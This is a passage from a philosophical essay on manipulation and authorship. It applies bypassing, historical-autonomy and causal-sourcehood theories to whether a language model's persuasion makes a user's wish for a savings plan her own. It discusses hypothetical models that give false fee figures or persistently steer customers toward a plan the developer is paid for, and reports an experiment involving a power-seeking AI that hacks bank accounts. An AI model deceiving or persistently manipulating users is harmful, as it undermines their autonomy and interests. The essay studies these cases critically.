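Paul could critically assess his values, endorse them and sustain them, but the scientists changed them without engaging any of these capacities. Philosophers call this bypassing. De Marco states and rejects the simplest bypassing view, which is that people don't act freely when they act on an attitude they acquired through bypassing, unless they arranged for the bypassing or consented to it.

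De Marco and Cyr explain what is wrong with such a simple view using Mele's case of Carl, who has committed to six months without snacks. A few times a day he feels a medium-strength urge to eat one. He can always resist, but occasionally he doesn't. Then a manipulator starts flashing subliminal messages about snacks. These give Carl roughly one extra urge a day, and he gives in to about 5% of the extra urges. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or came from a subliminal message.

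Over six months, Carl would eat about nine extra snacks (180 urges × 0.05). The manipulator is accountable for those nine, and would be accountable for nine million if there were a million Carls. But each Carl could have resisted each urge and is responsible for giving in. Influences this small are common in ordinary life. If a model lists plan X first and a user slightly favors whatever comes first, the order has probably bypassed her judgment, but the choice is hardly someone else's.

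Defenders of bypassing views therefore add that the change must be significant. De Marco lists several ways to measure this, including how many attitudes changed and by how much, how central they are to the person, and how easily she can resist or revise them. In later work that De Marco describes, McKenna counts only attitudes that the person can neither shed nor weaken by the time she acts and that she had no opportunity to assess critically. John Martin Fischer similarly writes of a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through one's character and reasoning.

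Most of what a language model writes doesn't bypass the user's judgment, because the user reads it and can consider it. This is true however much the user changes as a result. De Marco imagines a teaching method that reforms violent offenders as thoroughly as a compulsory drug would, but by engaging their capacities for control over their own minds. On a bypassing view, the drug may undermine their freedom, but the teaching doesn't. Bypassing also doesn't require a manipulator, as Natalie's storm shows, so we can ask whether a model bypassed a user's judgment without first establishing whether it intends anything.

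Deception is a more awkward case. If the model gives a false figure for the fees of plan X, the user may assess the figure carefully, compare it with the fees of plan Y and draw the conclusion it supports. Her judgment was fully engaged, so by the definition above the model didn't bypass it. Yet few people would say that her wish for X is as much her own as it would be if the figure were true. Perhaps a person working from false information lacks a fair opportunity to assess her wish. Bypassing theorists could say so, but they would then be explaining the case by unfairness rather than by bypassing.

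It is also hard to say what counts as an opportunity. Paul thought about his new values before he took out the loan, so if any chance to reflect were enough, he would have taken it out freely. But the implanted values wholly guided his reflection. De Marco contrasts Paul with Judith, in whom manipulators have implanted only a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane. The rest of Judith's mind is unchanged, so she can judge the desire by standards the manipulators didn't touch. If she decides on reflection that she doesn't want to change it, De Marco suggests, she can then act on it freely. If she wants to be rid of it, she can't act on it freely until she has had a chance to change it or learn to resist it.

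De Marco finds that no bypassing theorist has a fully developed account of how someone like Paul could become free. Mele suggests one way it might happen. Paul had always valued his own happiness above all, and the scientists did not change that value. If he discovers over the following year that nothing makes him happier than his children, he can embrace his new values because of something he valued before.

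The user who clicked on plan X because she saw the word "recommended" resembles Judith, though the influence on her was far weaker. X doesn't suit her plans, and she would probably drop the wish after an evening with her own budget. A model could give her that time by waiting a day before enrolling her. The user who talked to a model about money every week for a year is closer to Paul, since the views she would use to judge plan X came from those conversations. Unlike Paul, she could assess each step as it came, at first with views the model hadn't influenced. It is hard to say whether that is enough, because she may have assessed the later steps mainly with views she acquired in the earlier ones. A sensible check would be to find something she cared about before the conversations began, such as leaving money to her children, and ask whether plan X serves it.

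### Taking responsibility for a way of deciding

Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on the process that leads to an action, which they call a mechanism, more than on any single attitude. Ordinary practical reasoning is one example. In their view, people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism they have made their own by taking responsibility for that mechanism. According to Mele's summary, this involves seeing oneself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world, seeing oneself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and respect when acting from that mechanism, and basing both beliefs appropriately on one's evidence.

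A person doesn't have to take responsibility afresh for every action. Once she has taken responsibility for her practical reasoning, she is responsible for whatever comes from it, as long as the mechanism stays the same kind. Fischer and Ravizza (2000) make clear in *Replies* that taking responsibility must come first, which is why they consider moral responsibility historical.

Nearly every adult user meets this requirement, because she took responsibility for her practical reasoning long ago and uses it when she reads a model's recommendation just as she does when she reads a newspaper. Possible exceptions are people who no longer weigh the plans and want whatever the model suggests, which is arguably a different mechanism. A user who knows she is leaving the choice to the model, and accepts that she will have only herself to blame if it goes badly, has taken responsibility for deciding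 this way. That isn't true of a user who believes she is still thinking it through but in fact always ends up agreeing. The two users may be hard to tell apart, and the verdict also depends on how finely one divides mechanisms. If "reasoning with advice" is a single mechanism, both have made it their own.

Mele objects to the requirement itself with the story of Phil, a philosopher who has concluded that nobody is a fair target for resentment or respect. Phil is kind and helps his neighbours, and it seems odd to say that he isn't responsible for doing so. Fischer and Ravizza accept that he isn't. They compare him to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken and is passive about where the boat goes. Phil doesn't see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom, so he likewise lacks what they call "self-engagement". They admit this is only a sketch of a reply.

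In 2025 Mele changed the case to challenge the historical part of the view. Overnight, surgeons implant in Phil the belief that he is a fair target after all. The next morning he helps to build a house for a charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Readers who agree that Phil needs this belief to be responsible may still not think it matters that he got it from surgeons instead of from experience. Michael Bratman makes a related point, which Fischer and Ravizza quote. He imagines that a neurosurgeon gives him, without his consent, a harmonious set of desires that responds well to reasons. Bratman thinks she deserves criticism, but that it doesn't follow that she has failed to create a responsible agent.

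These objections cast doubt on whether it matters how a person came to her view of herself, but they don't show that the view itself is unimportant. For chatbots, the requirement is most useful for asking about delegation, specifically whether the user knows how much she relies on the model and accepts the consequences.

### Learning where the wish came from

The philosopher John Christman writes about autonomy, or self-government, which is closer to authorship than responsibility is. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

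In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later based the test on what a person would feel on learning how a trait arose. In his example, a devoted revolutionary discovers that she is devoted only because kidnappers once tortured her, which she had forgotten. If this discovery would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in question. Christman calls this strong reaction alienation. The person feels constrained by the trait, as though by an outside force, and wants to reject it.

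A person doesn't have to approve of how her wish was formed for it to be her own. Someone may think his upbringing was too strict and still accept the person it made him. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman 1993) gives the example of loving to play the piano while hating the methods of the crotchety old teacher who taught you.

This distinction works well for plan X. Suppose users were told that the model recommends X to everyone because the company that runs X pays for it. The user who dislikes fees checks that X has the lowest fees, is annoyed with the model, and still wants X. The user who clicked on the word "recommended" probably no longer wants it. A user who relied on a false figure for the fees will reject her wish once she learns how she formed it, so the test detects the deception that a bypassing view may miss. A company could run a version of the test by disclosing the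 payment to some customers before enrolling them and counting how many withdrew.

The count would need careful interpretation, because some customers might withdraw out of irritation even though X suits them, and others might stay because changing plans is a nuisance. Christman concedes that his own test has a similar problem, because what a person would do in an imagined situation can depend on irrelevant accidents.

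A deeper objection, which the structuralist check also faced, is that the model may have shaped the standards the user would apply in this review. Suppose the user who changed over a year also came to believe that language models understand money better than people do. If someone showed her how the conversations had turned her from a cautious saver into a bold one, she might be grateful. The kidnappers could similarly have taught their victim that a just cause excuses any method of recruitment. One could also ask whether the person would accept the history of her standards, but she would need further standards to answer, and the model might have shaped those too.

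Christman replies that the imagined review doesn't count if distorting factors guarantee a particular result. He mentions drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that stops someone from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits her chances to raise questions and reach her own conclusions. It is then enough that nothing has fixed the outcome of the review in advance, so there is no need to trace each standard back to its source.

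That handles the revolutionary if her captors' schooling was harsh enough. Whether it handles the user is less clear. A year of weekly conversations makes her approval more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since she also has friends, newspapers and a bank statement. Christman could lower the bar so that anything that merely biases reflection disqualifies it. But he reviews evidence that people's views of themselves are systematically distorted. For instance, they find flaws in unflattering evidence, and take credit for successes while blaming circumstances for failures. Nobody would be autonomous with a bar that low, and he acknowledges that the condition needs refining for this reason.

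His 2009 version, which *Autonomous by Default* (Quante 2013) quotes in full, begins to give a better answer by requiring the person to reflect "over a variety of conditions". The user could review her wish after a month without the model, with a sceptical friend, or after hearing another adviser argue for plan Y. If she still approves of it each time, her approval is less likely to be an echo of the original conversations, though it still might be. The 2009 version applies to a person's basic values and commitments, so it fits her new boldness about money better than her wish for a particular plan.

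Quante thinks the test is too lenient in any case, because only deep alienation counts against autonomy. People can have many attitudes between wanting to be rid of a trait and wholeheartedly endorsing it, and he finds nothing in Christman's account that distinguishes among them. A user would pass the test if she learned about the payment and felt uneasy but couldn't be bothered to switch. That may be acceptable for a savings plan, but one would want more than the absence of deep alienation for a change in her politics or her marriage.

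### Users with no earlier view

A historical requirement is negative if a person must not have a certain kind of history, and positive if they must have a certain kind. Mele's is negative, because people satisfy it as long as the four conditions aren't all true of them. Fischer and Ravizza's is positive, because they require people to have taken responsibility beforehand.

Mele tests the difference with instant agents like McKenna's Suzie Instant. His own example is Athena, who appears by magic with beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them. When she first acts, she has no past as an agent. A positive requirement, as Mele understands it, entails that no possible being could be responsible for its first action. He thinks Athena, if possible, would be a counterexample. A negative requirement leaves open whether she is responsible, since nobody has manipulated her.

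Mele doesn't insist that Athena is possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of the mind, a being with no past would have no thoughts, and so couldn't act. Mele therefore also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years, endow with a copy of a real person's psychology, and wake for no more than a minute. He is undecided about whether a minuteling would be responsible for its first decision. But he thinks we would learn almost nothing more about responsibility by adding a positive requirement to his four-part rule, such as that a responsible person must have acted at least once before.

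No user of a chatbot is an instant agent, but many arrive with no view on the matter. A woman of twenty-two who has just started her first job, for example, might ask a model what to do with her savings. She has never heard of plan X or plan Y, and by the end of the conversation she wants X. A positive requirement on the wish itself, such as having formed a view about savings before taking advice, is too strict. It would mean that her wish isn't her own, and that nobody could author a first wish on any subject, even one that came from a library book. A positive requirement on the person is more reasonable, and she meets Fischer and Ravizza's version, since she is used to making decisions and answering for them.

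A negative requirement on the wish suits her better than a positive one, because someone with no earlier values on the subject can meet it. Mele's own rule excludes too little to help much here, since she had no earlier values about savings plans for the model to overturn. A broader rule would require that the model didn't deceive her or produce a significant change that she had no fair chance to assess.

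She isn't a blank slate, either. Mele discusses Mickey, a nice little boy who isn't yet morally responsible for anything. If manipulators gave him a rascal's values overnight and he was gleefully unkind the next day, it would seem unfair to blame him. One of Mele's reasons is that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of some of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, so he had a little control over the values he lost. The young saver similarly has some attitudes to risk, debt and her family, even if she has never applied them to a savings plan. She can use them to assess the recommendation, though she has less to go on than a user who arrived wanting plan Y. Whether her opportunity is fair therefore depends more on the information she gets from the model, including whether she hears about plan Y at all.

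## Causal sourcehood: the most invariant cause is the source

Structuralists study the user's present mind and historicists study how it came to be that way, but the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias start from the action. In their 2017 account, they compare the action's causes and ask which would still have produced it if circumstances had been different. The source of the action is the agent if that cause is her own decision, or the planner if it is someone else's plan. This soft-line reply to manipulation arguments gives weight to whether the party that influenced the user was aiming at the result, which the other views can mostly ignore.

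### Danny and Manny

Danny lives in a deterministic universe. On a deserted street he finds a wallet with its owner's ID and $500 inside, thinks for a while about returning it, and keeps the money. Manny's life runs exactly like Danny's, including the theft, but the goddess Diana assembled the zygote he grew from because she wanted that theft to happen thirty years later. Manny is adapted from Mele's Ernie, with the name changed and the crime added. Both men meet the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. Deery and Nahmias want to explain how Danny can be responsible for his theft if Manny isn't.

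A simple intervention doesn't separate the two men. Set either man's decision to "return the wallet" and he returns it, so each decision is a cause of what follows. The difference, as Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, explain, lies in how Manny's decision compares with Diana's. Deery and Nahmias measure the strength of a causal relation, which they call its invariance, in two ways. Tierney and Glick label these reliability and stability:

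- **Reliability:** With the background circumstances held fixed, the cause predicts the effect under a wide range of interventions on the cause. De Marco and Cyr give the example of a world-class darts player. If she decides to aim for the triple twenty she hits it, and if she decides to aim for the bullseye she hits that.
- **Stability:** The cause goes on predicting the effect when the background circumstances change. Far from any hospital, a shot to the leg and a shot to the heart may both kill. If a doctor had been nearby, the person shot in the leg would probably have lived, so the shot to the heart is the more stable cause of death.

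The causal source of an event is the cause most strongly related to it on these measures. Deery and Nahmias add that a person acts freely and is responsible for her action only if the action's source lies in her own agency, meaning the psychological features that compatibilists consider sufficient for free will. In some passages they say only that she is less free or responsible if the source lies elsewhere.

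Deery and Nahmias accept that Diana and Manny tie on reliability. If Manny had decided to return the wallet, he would have returned it. If Diana had wanted him to return it, she would have made a zygote that grew into a man who did. The argument therefore depends on stability. Deery and Nahmias imagine that just after Manny decides to keep the money, his sister sends a message that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away. His decision could not have allowed for the message, because he didn't know it was coming. Diana would have foreseen it and made the zygote a little differently, perhaps so that he switched off his phone that morning. Her decision therefore leads to the theft in circumstances where his doesn't, so she is the source.

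Nobody caused Danny's theft in this way. His parents' decision to have a child led to it only through thirty years of events that could easily have gone differently. Danny's own decision is the strongest cause of the theft, so he is its source even though his universe is deterministic.

### A passing remark and a standing aim

Suppose two models each talk to a customer who prefers savings plan Y. The casual model mentions once that plan X has low fees, and would have dropped the subject if its customer had shown no interest. The persistent model writes the same sentence, but if that had failed, it would have tried something else, such as a comparison with what her colleagues save or a reminder the following week. Each customer comes to want X as soon as she reads about the fees, and her model then enrols her, so the two transcripts are identical.

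One can compare the causes by varying the circumstances and asking whether each cause would still have led to enrolment in X. The last column of the table starts when the customer wants X and leaves out the models' contribution, just as Tierney and Glick ignore Diana when they judge how stable Manny's decision is.

| Circumstances | Casual model's remark | Persistent model's aim | Customer's wish for X |
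|---|---|---|---|
| As they actually were | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It rains on the day she enrols | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She skims past the sentence about fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| A newspaper article puts her off X before she enrols | No | Yes | No |
| The enrolment form crashes and she forgets about it | No | Yes | No |

The customer's wish leads to X in three of the five rows and the casual model's remark in only two, so her wish is the stronger cause and she is the source of her enrolment. The persistent model's aim leads to X in all five, so on Deery and Nahmias's account the model is the source. Comparing the causes by reliability gives a similar result. If the casual model had mentioned some obscure plan Z, she would probably have ignored it, but if the persistent model had aimed at Z, it would have kept going until she wanted Z.

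A different list of circumstances could change the scores, but the last two rows show that, to be the source, the model must be ready to revive the customer's wish if it fades. If the persistent model made sure that she wanted X and then did nothing more, its aim could lead to the enrolment only through her wish, so the aim would be no more stable a cause than the wish. Diana counts as the source because she allows for the message from Mars, which arrives after Manny has made up his mind.

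In this account, an aim is a pattern of behaviour. Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* highlights equifinality, an idea Deery and Nahmias take from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. A process has equifinality if it reaches the same outcome from many starting conditions. A thermostat has a little of it, and a language model can have a lot without being conscious, so we can ask whether a model aims at X without first settling whether it has a mind. Gideon Yaffe holds a related view, which De Marco and Cyr discuss. He says that a manipulator tracks how the victim responds to reasons and would put her back on course if she strayed, while mere bad luck would let her stray. He thinks this tracking doesn't require an intention.

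Neither the attribution test nor the 54-point effect of the recommendation can distinguish these two models, because neither measures what a model would do after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt changes the minds of 75% of the customers who still want Y, as the recommendation did in the original example. One attempt leaves 20% of all customers wanting Y, a second leaves 5%, and a third about 1%. One way to tell the models apart is to watch what they do with customers who turn down the first suggestion. Another is to vary when the customer's wish is set to Y. If it is set a moment before enrolment, both models enrol her in Y and pass the attribution test. If it is set a week earlier, the casual model still enrols her in Y, but the persistent model has a week to bring her back to X.

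Torek adds a reason to think that a manipulator's aim takes something away from the person manipulated. Diana's control over the theft doesn't depend on how the man she designed deliberates, since she could have used many other motives to get the same result. Torek says her control usurps his. Low fees persuaded the persistent model's customer, but if she hadn't cared about fees, the model would have found something she did care about. She may still think that her concern about fees explains her enrolment.

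### Aims that were never needed

Some customers wanted X before they spoke to any model. The persistent model would have pushed them toward X if they had wavered, but they didn't. These customers resemble Frank in a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous. A neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank's brain and will make him choose a certain way if he isn't about to do so on his own. Frank chooses that way without intervention, and many philosophers conclude that he is responsible even though he couldn't have chosen otherwise.

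Deery and Nahmias agree about Frank, because the neuroscientist's decision to do nothing isn't an actual cause of Frank's choice and so can't be its source. De Marco and Cyr aren't sure that this answer works, because one could point instead to the neuroscientist's earlier decision to ensure the choice. That decision is stably and reliably related to the choice, and it may count as a cause under the interventionist definition. The account seems to need to require also that the manipulator actually did something that made a difference. With that requirement, a customer who wanted X all along remains the source of her enrolment, however persistent the model would have been.

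De Marco and Cyr offer a harder case. Mac owns a machine that can turn a kind person into a killer by radio signal. While he is driving, a bump tips his coffee cup onto the button, and the machine happens to be pointing at Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She wakes with a killer's values and kills her neighbour. In one version, Claudia is a stranger to Mac. In the other, she was his next target, and he would have used the machine on her that evening. On Deery and Nahmias's account, Claudia seems to be the source of the killing in the first version and Mac in the second. De Marco and Cyr find this strange, since the accident did exactly the same thing to her in both versions.

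The objection applies to the two models. Both customers read the same sentence and formed the same wish for the same reason. Their minds match, so a structuralist would treat them alike, as would a historicist who looks only at how each wish was formed. Deery and Nahmias would treat them differently because the persistent model had further plans it never needed to use. These unused plans hardly seem to make one customer's wish less her own. They more plausibly affect whether the enrolment also expresses the model's aim. If a broker is determined to sell a client a certain fund and his first pitch works, the sale is his achievement in a way it wouldn't be if he had mentioned the fund in passing. So the account gives better support for counting the model as a second author than for denying that the customer is one.

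### The earliest robust cause

Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, proposes a related theory based on stability, which he calls robustness. In his view, the person responsible for an effect is the earliest agent who robustly caused it, as long as she did so through an action that served her long-term interests. The more robustly she caused the effect, the more responsible she is.

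Usher understands control as the ability to keep to a goal despite obstacles. He discusses a driver who turns right at a crossroads in a car that, unknown to her, can't turn left. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the process behind her decision could have responded to a good reason to go left. Usher asks whether she could have steered around an obstacle and still gone right. By Usher's measure, the persistent model has a great deal of control over the customer's enrolment and the casual model has almost none.

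To find the "earliest" robust cause of an effect, one traces its robust causes backwards until the earlier causes are no longer robust. Usher thinks this happens at points where small differences would have changed the course of events. For the casual model's customer, the search stops at her wish, because she noticed the remark about fees largely by luck. For the persistent model's customer, the search continues to the model's aim and might go further. If the developer wanted to sell plan X and would have replaced any model that sold too little of it, the developer's aim is an earlier robust cause than the model's. Usher's requirement about long-term interests also points towards the developer, since it is doubtful that a language model has such interests.

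Usher and Deery and Nahmias disagree about Diana. Usher thinks that Manny is responsible because Diana acts thirty years too early. If it rained on the day of the theft, she could do nothing about it. Tierney and Glick reply that he is asking the wrong question. To judge stability, one imagines a world in which it was going to rain that day, and in that world Diana would have planned for the rain. De Marco and Cyr object to any view that requires the manipulator to stay on watch. A manipulator could die straight after the operation, and the victim would seem no more responsible for that. (They observe that dead manipulators "tend to be offline".)

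Ordinary manipulators can't do what Diana does. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that perfect prediction is impossible in a universe with our laws, even a deterministic one, because no information travels faster than light. They imagine a chain of 5,000 dominoes that will light up a "Happy New Year" sign after exactly 500 seconds. Just as the first domino falls, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation arrives 500 seconds later and knocks out the switch. Nobody on Earth could have known about the flare when the dominoes started to fall.

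De Marco and Cyr answer that controlling someone doesn't require perfect prediction, since people carry out long-term plans without it. One way to do so is to detect when something has gone wrong and try again, as the persistent model does. The model can also be the source of an enrolment without being infallible, as long as its aim is more stable than the customer's wish, and many people's wishes about savings plans are not very stable.

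### Manipulators with no aim

Pereboom's standard answer to people who think the manipulator's intentions matter is to replace the neuroscientists who control Professor Plum with a machine that arose spontaneously, without a designer, as *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* reports. Plum's mind works exactly as before, and Pereboom thinks Plum still isn't responsible for killing White. If he is right, the neuroscientists' intentions are not what excused Plum in the original case.

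On Deery and Nahmias's account, this machine is not the source of the killing. It has no goal, so if things had been slightly different, it would have affected Plum differently or not at all. Deery and Nahmias take the hard line on cases where a manipulator can't ensure the result, and accept that the manipulated person may be responsible. Tierney and Glick doubt that this makes the account better than other soft-line replies, because defenders of manipulation arguments readily replace the manipulator with a machine or a force field.

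De Marco and Cyr show that the account has the same difficulty when the manipulator is human but incompetent. A trainee neurosurgeon tries to turn Nelida, a very kind person, into a killer. He succeeds by pure luck, and Nelida, an excellent shot, kills her neighbour. Most of his later patients die during surgery, and one survivor is left with an unrelated obsession. Almost any change would have made the operation on Nelida fail, so the surgeon's decision is a very unstable cause of the killing, while her own decision is a stable one. The account therefore makes Nelida the source. But anyone who excuses Sally, whose values expert psychologists replaced overnight, will want to excuse Nelida too.

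A language model's influence can be harmful even if the model has no aim. An unlucky run of conversations could leave a user with an outlook she would once have rejected, and on Deery and Nahmias's account, she would be the source of whatever she then asked for. Anyone who looks only for a rival source will miss such cases.

### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can point to different people. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday evening, and does so. Her decision is the more reliable cause of the murder. If she had chosen a different method or day, the murder would have changed to match, whereas the boss decided little more than whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause. The assassin was working for him, so she would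 have gone ahead despite a cold or bad weather, and if she had failed, he could have hired someone else. Deery and Nahmias don't say how to weigh reliability against stability.

Tierney and Glick go through the possible repairs and find a fault in each:

- **The murder has no source.** Then neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible, although either of them would have been if they had acted alone.
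- **Being strongest on one measure is enough.** Then both are sources, which seems right. But Manny ties with Diana on reliability, so he becomes a source of his theft just as Danny is, and the contrast between them is gone.
- **Reliability decides.** Then only the assassin is responsible, and the reason is that there were many ways for her to carry out the murder, which seems beside the point.
- **Stability decides.** Then only the boss is responsible. Worse, suppose a driver who should have been paying attention crashes at a pothole. The pothole may well be the more stable cause of the crash, but it would be absurd to excuse the driver on that ground. The same problem arises if the more stable cause is a careful truck driver whose heavy vehicle made the crash much worse.
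- **Being a source comes in degrees.** Then the boss and the assassin are both sources to some extent, which also seems right. But Manny's decision is exactly as reliable and as stable as Danny's, so they are sources to the same degree, and again the contrast is gone.

One could preserve the contrast in the last repair by requiring the degrees to add up to one, so that Diana's large share leaves little for Manny. Tierney and Glick reply that several people can each be fully responsible for something they do together. Under this rule, any extra cause, however slight, would also reduce Manny's share, which would make most of Deery and Nahmias's argument unnecessary.

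Another possible defence is to count the boss's order among the assassin's own reasons for acting. Her decision would then be at least as stable as his, but she would be the only source, and the boss would escape responsibility. Tierney and Glick also suspect that this defence is circular. We were supposed to use the causal model to work out who acted freely, so we shouldn't rely on a theory of free action to draw it.

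The same conflict can arise between a developer and a model. A developer that wants to sell plan X resembles the boss, since it could train another model if the first one sold too little. The model resembles the assassin, since it chooses what to say to each customer and when. If the model's choice of words predicts the details of the enrolment, and the developer's goal predicts that some enrolment like it will happen, it is a mistake to look for a single source.

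Deery and Nahmias can't easily give up the claim that there is a single source, because they need to distinguish Manny from Danny to defend compatibilism. People who want to know whose preferences an enrolment expresses don't have that problem, so they can adopt the repair on which being a source comes in degrees and say that the customer, the persistent model and the developer are all sources. Deery and Nahmias themselves allow for ties, and Torek objects to their phrase "the causal source" because "superlative sourcehood is not singular sourcehood". The pothole example is then not much of a problem, because an author has to have aimed at the outcome, and a pothole has no aims and the truck driver wasn't aiming at a crash.

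On this version, Diana's sourcehood doesn't reduce Manny's degree of sourcehood. Likewise, the model's persistence makes it a source of the enrolment too, but doesn't make the customer any less of one. Someone who thinks the persistence also makes the wish less the customer's own will need a different argument, perhaps that the model wore down her judgment or that she would reject the wish if she knew how she came by it.

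Tierney and Glick think the account is better suited to the practical question of where an intervention would most change an outcome. The answer can be useful whoever is responsible. For example, filling in the pothole may prevent more crashes than lecturing drivers. Talking one customer out of plan X does little good if the persistent model will talk her back into it next week, so a regulator who wants fewer such enrolments should try to change the model's aim or the developer's.

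### How people rate manipulated agents

Psychologists have tested whether people judge manipulation in the way Deery and Nahmias suggest. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports the largest set of experiments, seven online studies with 480 Americans recruited for each. Every participant read one story in which one party affects another, whose action kills someone. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill, and he deliberately knocks a table onto a man. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman does the same thing because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

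Participants rated each party on a scale from 1 to 7 for causation, free will, blame and moral responsibility, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. The businessman's average was 5.74 with the pigeon and 3.52 with the tourist and his drug. De Marco and Cyr point out that these versions differ in more than the presence of a manipulator, because the drug also changes the businessman far more than the hot coffee does.

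Murray and Lombrozo's other six experiments partly separate such factors by adding one feature at a time. Ratings of the second party did not reliably depend on whether the first party was a human or an animal, whether a human first party acted intentionally, or whether he foresaw what the second party would do. Three other features lowered the ratings. The table gives the averages for stories in which the second party intended the death. The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they varied.

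| What the first party did | Second party's rating with this feature | Rating without it | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended the second party's action | 5.47 | 5.83 | 0.24 |
| Also intended the death | 4.87 | 5.44 | 0.35 |
| Also bypassed the second party's reasoning, for example with a drug | 3.63 | 5.42 | 1.17 |

Most people therefore hold the manipulated person less responsible when the manipulator has an aim, as Deery and Nahmias would expect, but only slightly less. Bypassing has a much larger effect, which fits the historicist views better. Of the three factors, only bypassing brought the rating below the midpoint of 4. When the tourist planned the death but relied on how the businessman would react to hot coffee, participants still held the businessman largely responsible. A recommendation is more like the coffee than the drug, because it works through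 what the user already cares about.

Even the small effect of an aim may have little to do with manipulation. Murray and Lombrozo found that the second party's intentions also lowered the first party's ratings, and the two effects weren't reliably different in size. The businessman can't have influenced the tourist, who acts first. Participants may give each person less responsibility when two people want the same outcome. The manipulator lowered the victim's ratings significantly more than the victim lowered the manipulator's only in the experiments with bypassing.

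Murray and Lombrozo nevertheless explain their results in terms close to Deery and Nahmias's. They propose that the more steps an agent intends, the more robustly the outcome depends on that agent and the less robustly it depends on others. Their stories don't test this directly, because participants read that the tourist would not have caused Cedric's death if his action hadn't led to the businessman's. If participants took the tourist's intention as a sign that he would have found another way to cause the death, they contradicted what they had read.

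In a scenario from Phillips and Shaw (2015), as Murray and Lombrozo describe it, a government influences a group of workers, who then attack a village. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had manipulated them into the attack on purpose than when its influence was unintentional or worked in an unplanned way. Deery and Nahmias cite this kind of result in support of their view. De Marco and Cyr reply that the difference in blame was small and that the workers didn't undergo an overnight reversal like Sally's. Murray and Lombrozo also report a study by Adam Feltz (2013) that is relevant to Pereboom's mindless machine. Participants excused a person less when a brain tumour had produced his behaviour than when another agent had. So people seem to distinguish between manipulators and mindless causes, which Pereboom thinks they have no good reason to do.

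### Aims and roles when one party is an AI

The experiments Carro and Lagnado published in 2026 include a direct test of whether an AI's own goal matters. About 160 people each read one of three versions of the bank-hacking story. In the two versions already described, the user either ordered the hacking or asked only for money. In the third, the AI chose both the goal and the means. It worked out that money would increase its influence over society, then decided to hack the accounts.

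Participants gave this power-seeking AI a causal rating of 78 out of 100, compared with 80 for the AI that had chosen only the means, and they blamed the two almost equally. The user's causal rating was also similar in the two versions, at 48 and 51. The gap between AI and user was moderate in both (0.58 and 0.69 standard deviations of the differences between participants' AI and user ratings). Once the AI had chosen to commit the crime, having a further aim of its own did not raise its ratings, which is some evidence against the idea that people look for the party with the most far-reaching plan.

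The role-swapped stories, in which an AI gives the instructions and a human does the hacking, come closer to the case of a model that shapes what a user does. Carro and Lagnado tested 160 people. When the AI told the human to hack the accounts, participants gave the AI a causal rating of about 57 and the human 83. When the AI told the human only to make money, the AI's rating fell below 30 and the human's rose above 90. Participants gave the AI a larger causal role when its instruction specified what the human then did. By analogy, they might assign a larger role to a model that talked a user into plan X than to one that only told her to save more.

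In another study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. In the story where the user had asked only for money, this lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same. Nobody had told participants to divide a fixed amount of causation. Their judgments depended partly on how many parties the story mentioned, which is a reason not to treat the ratings as measures of anyone's share.

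Ratings like these are useful for checking claims about what people find intuitive. Murray and Lombrozo use theirs against manipulation arguments, whose first premise is supposed to be obvious. Participants found it obvious only when the manipulator bypassed someone's reasoning, which ordinary determinism doesn't do. Ratings can also help predict how juries will react, since, as Carro and Lagnado note, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

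But these ratings don't establish that the participants were right. A structuralist can reply that most participants are mistaken to excuse the drugged businessman, though she would have to explain why. The experiments also measured judgments about causation, blame, responsibility and similar matters, but not about whose preferences an action expressed. None of the stories involved an AI that produced a wish in a user and then carried it out for her. A direct test would describe the casual model to one group and the persistent model to another, keep the conversation and the enrolment identical, and ask each group whose preference the enrolment expressed.

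## History-sensitive structuralism, and how the views judge the same cases

One repair to causal sourcehood was to let it come in degrees. Taylor Cyr, in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck* (2020), also uses degrees to address the dispute between structuralists and historicists. He proposes history-sensitive structuralism, on which a person's psychology at the time of an action determines whether she is responsible for it, and her history affects how responsible she is. Suppose brainwashers turned Beth into a tireless philosopher like her colleague Ann. On his view, Beth is responsible when she stays late to review a manuscript, but less responsible than Ann would be for doing the same thing.

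If Cyr is right, a weaker form of the undercutting defeater still applies. When an action depends on the user's wish and she stands behind that wish, we can conclude that she is an author of the action, but we can't yet tell to what degree. Learning that a model produced the wish is a reason to lower our estimate of that degree.

### Luck in one's first character

Thomas Nagel introduced the term constitutive luck for luck in being the kind of person you are. Cyr uses it in an argument against every kind of historicism:

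1. People whose characters are entirely a matter of luck can be responsible for what they do.
2. Some manipulated people, such as Beth, don't differ in any relevant way from people who act responsibly from characters that are entirely a matter of luck.
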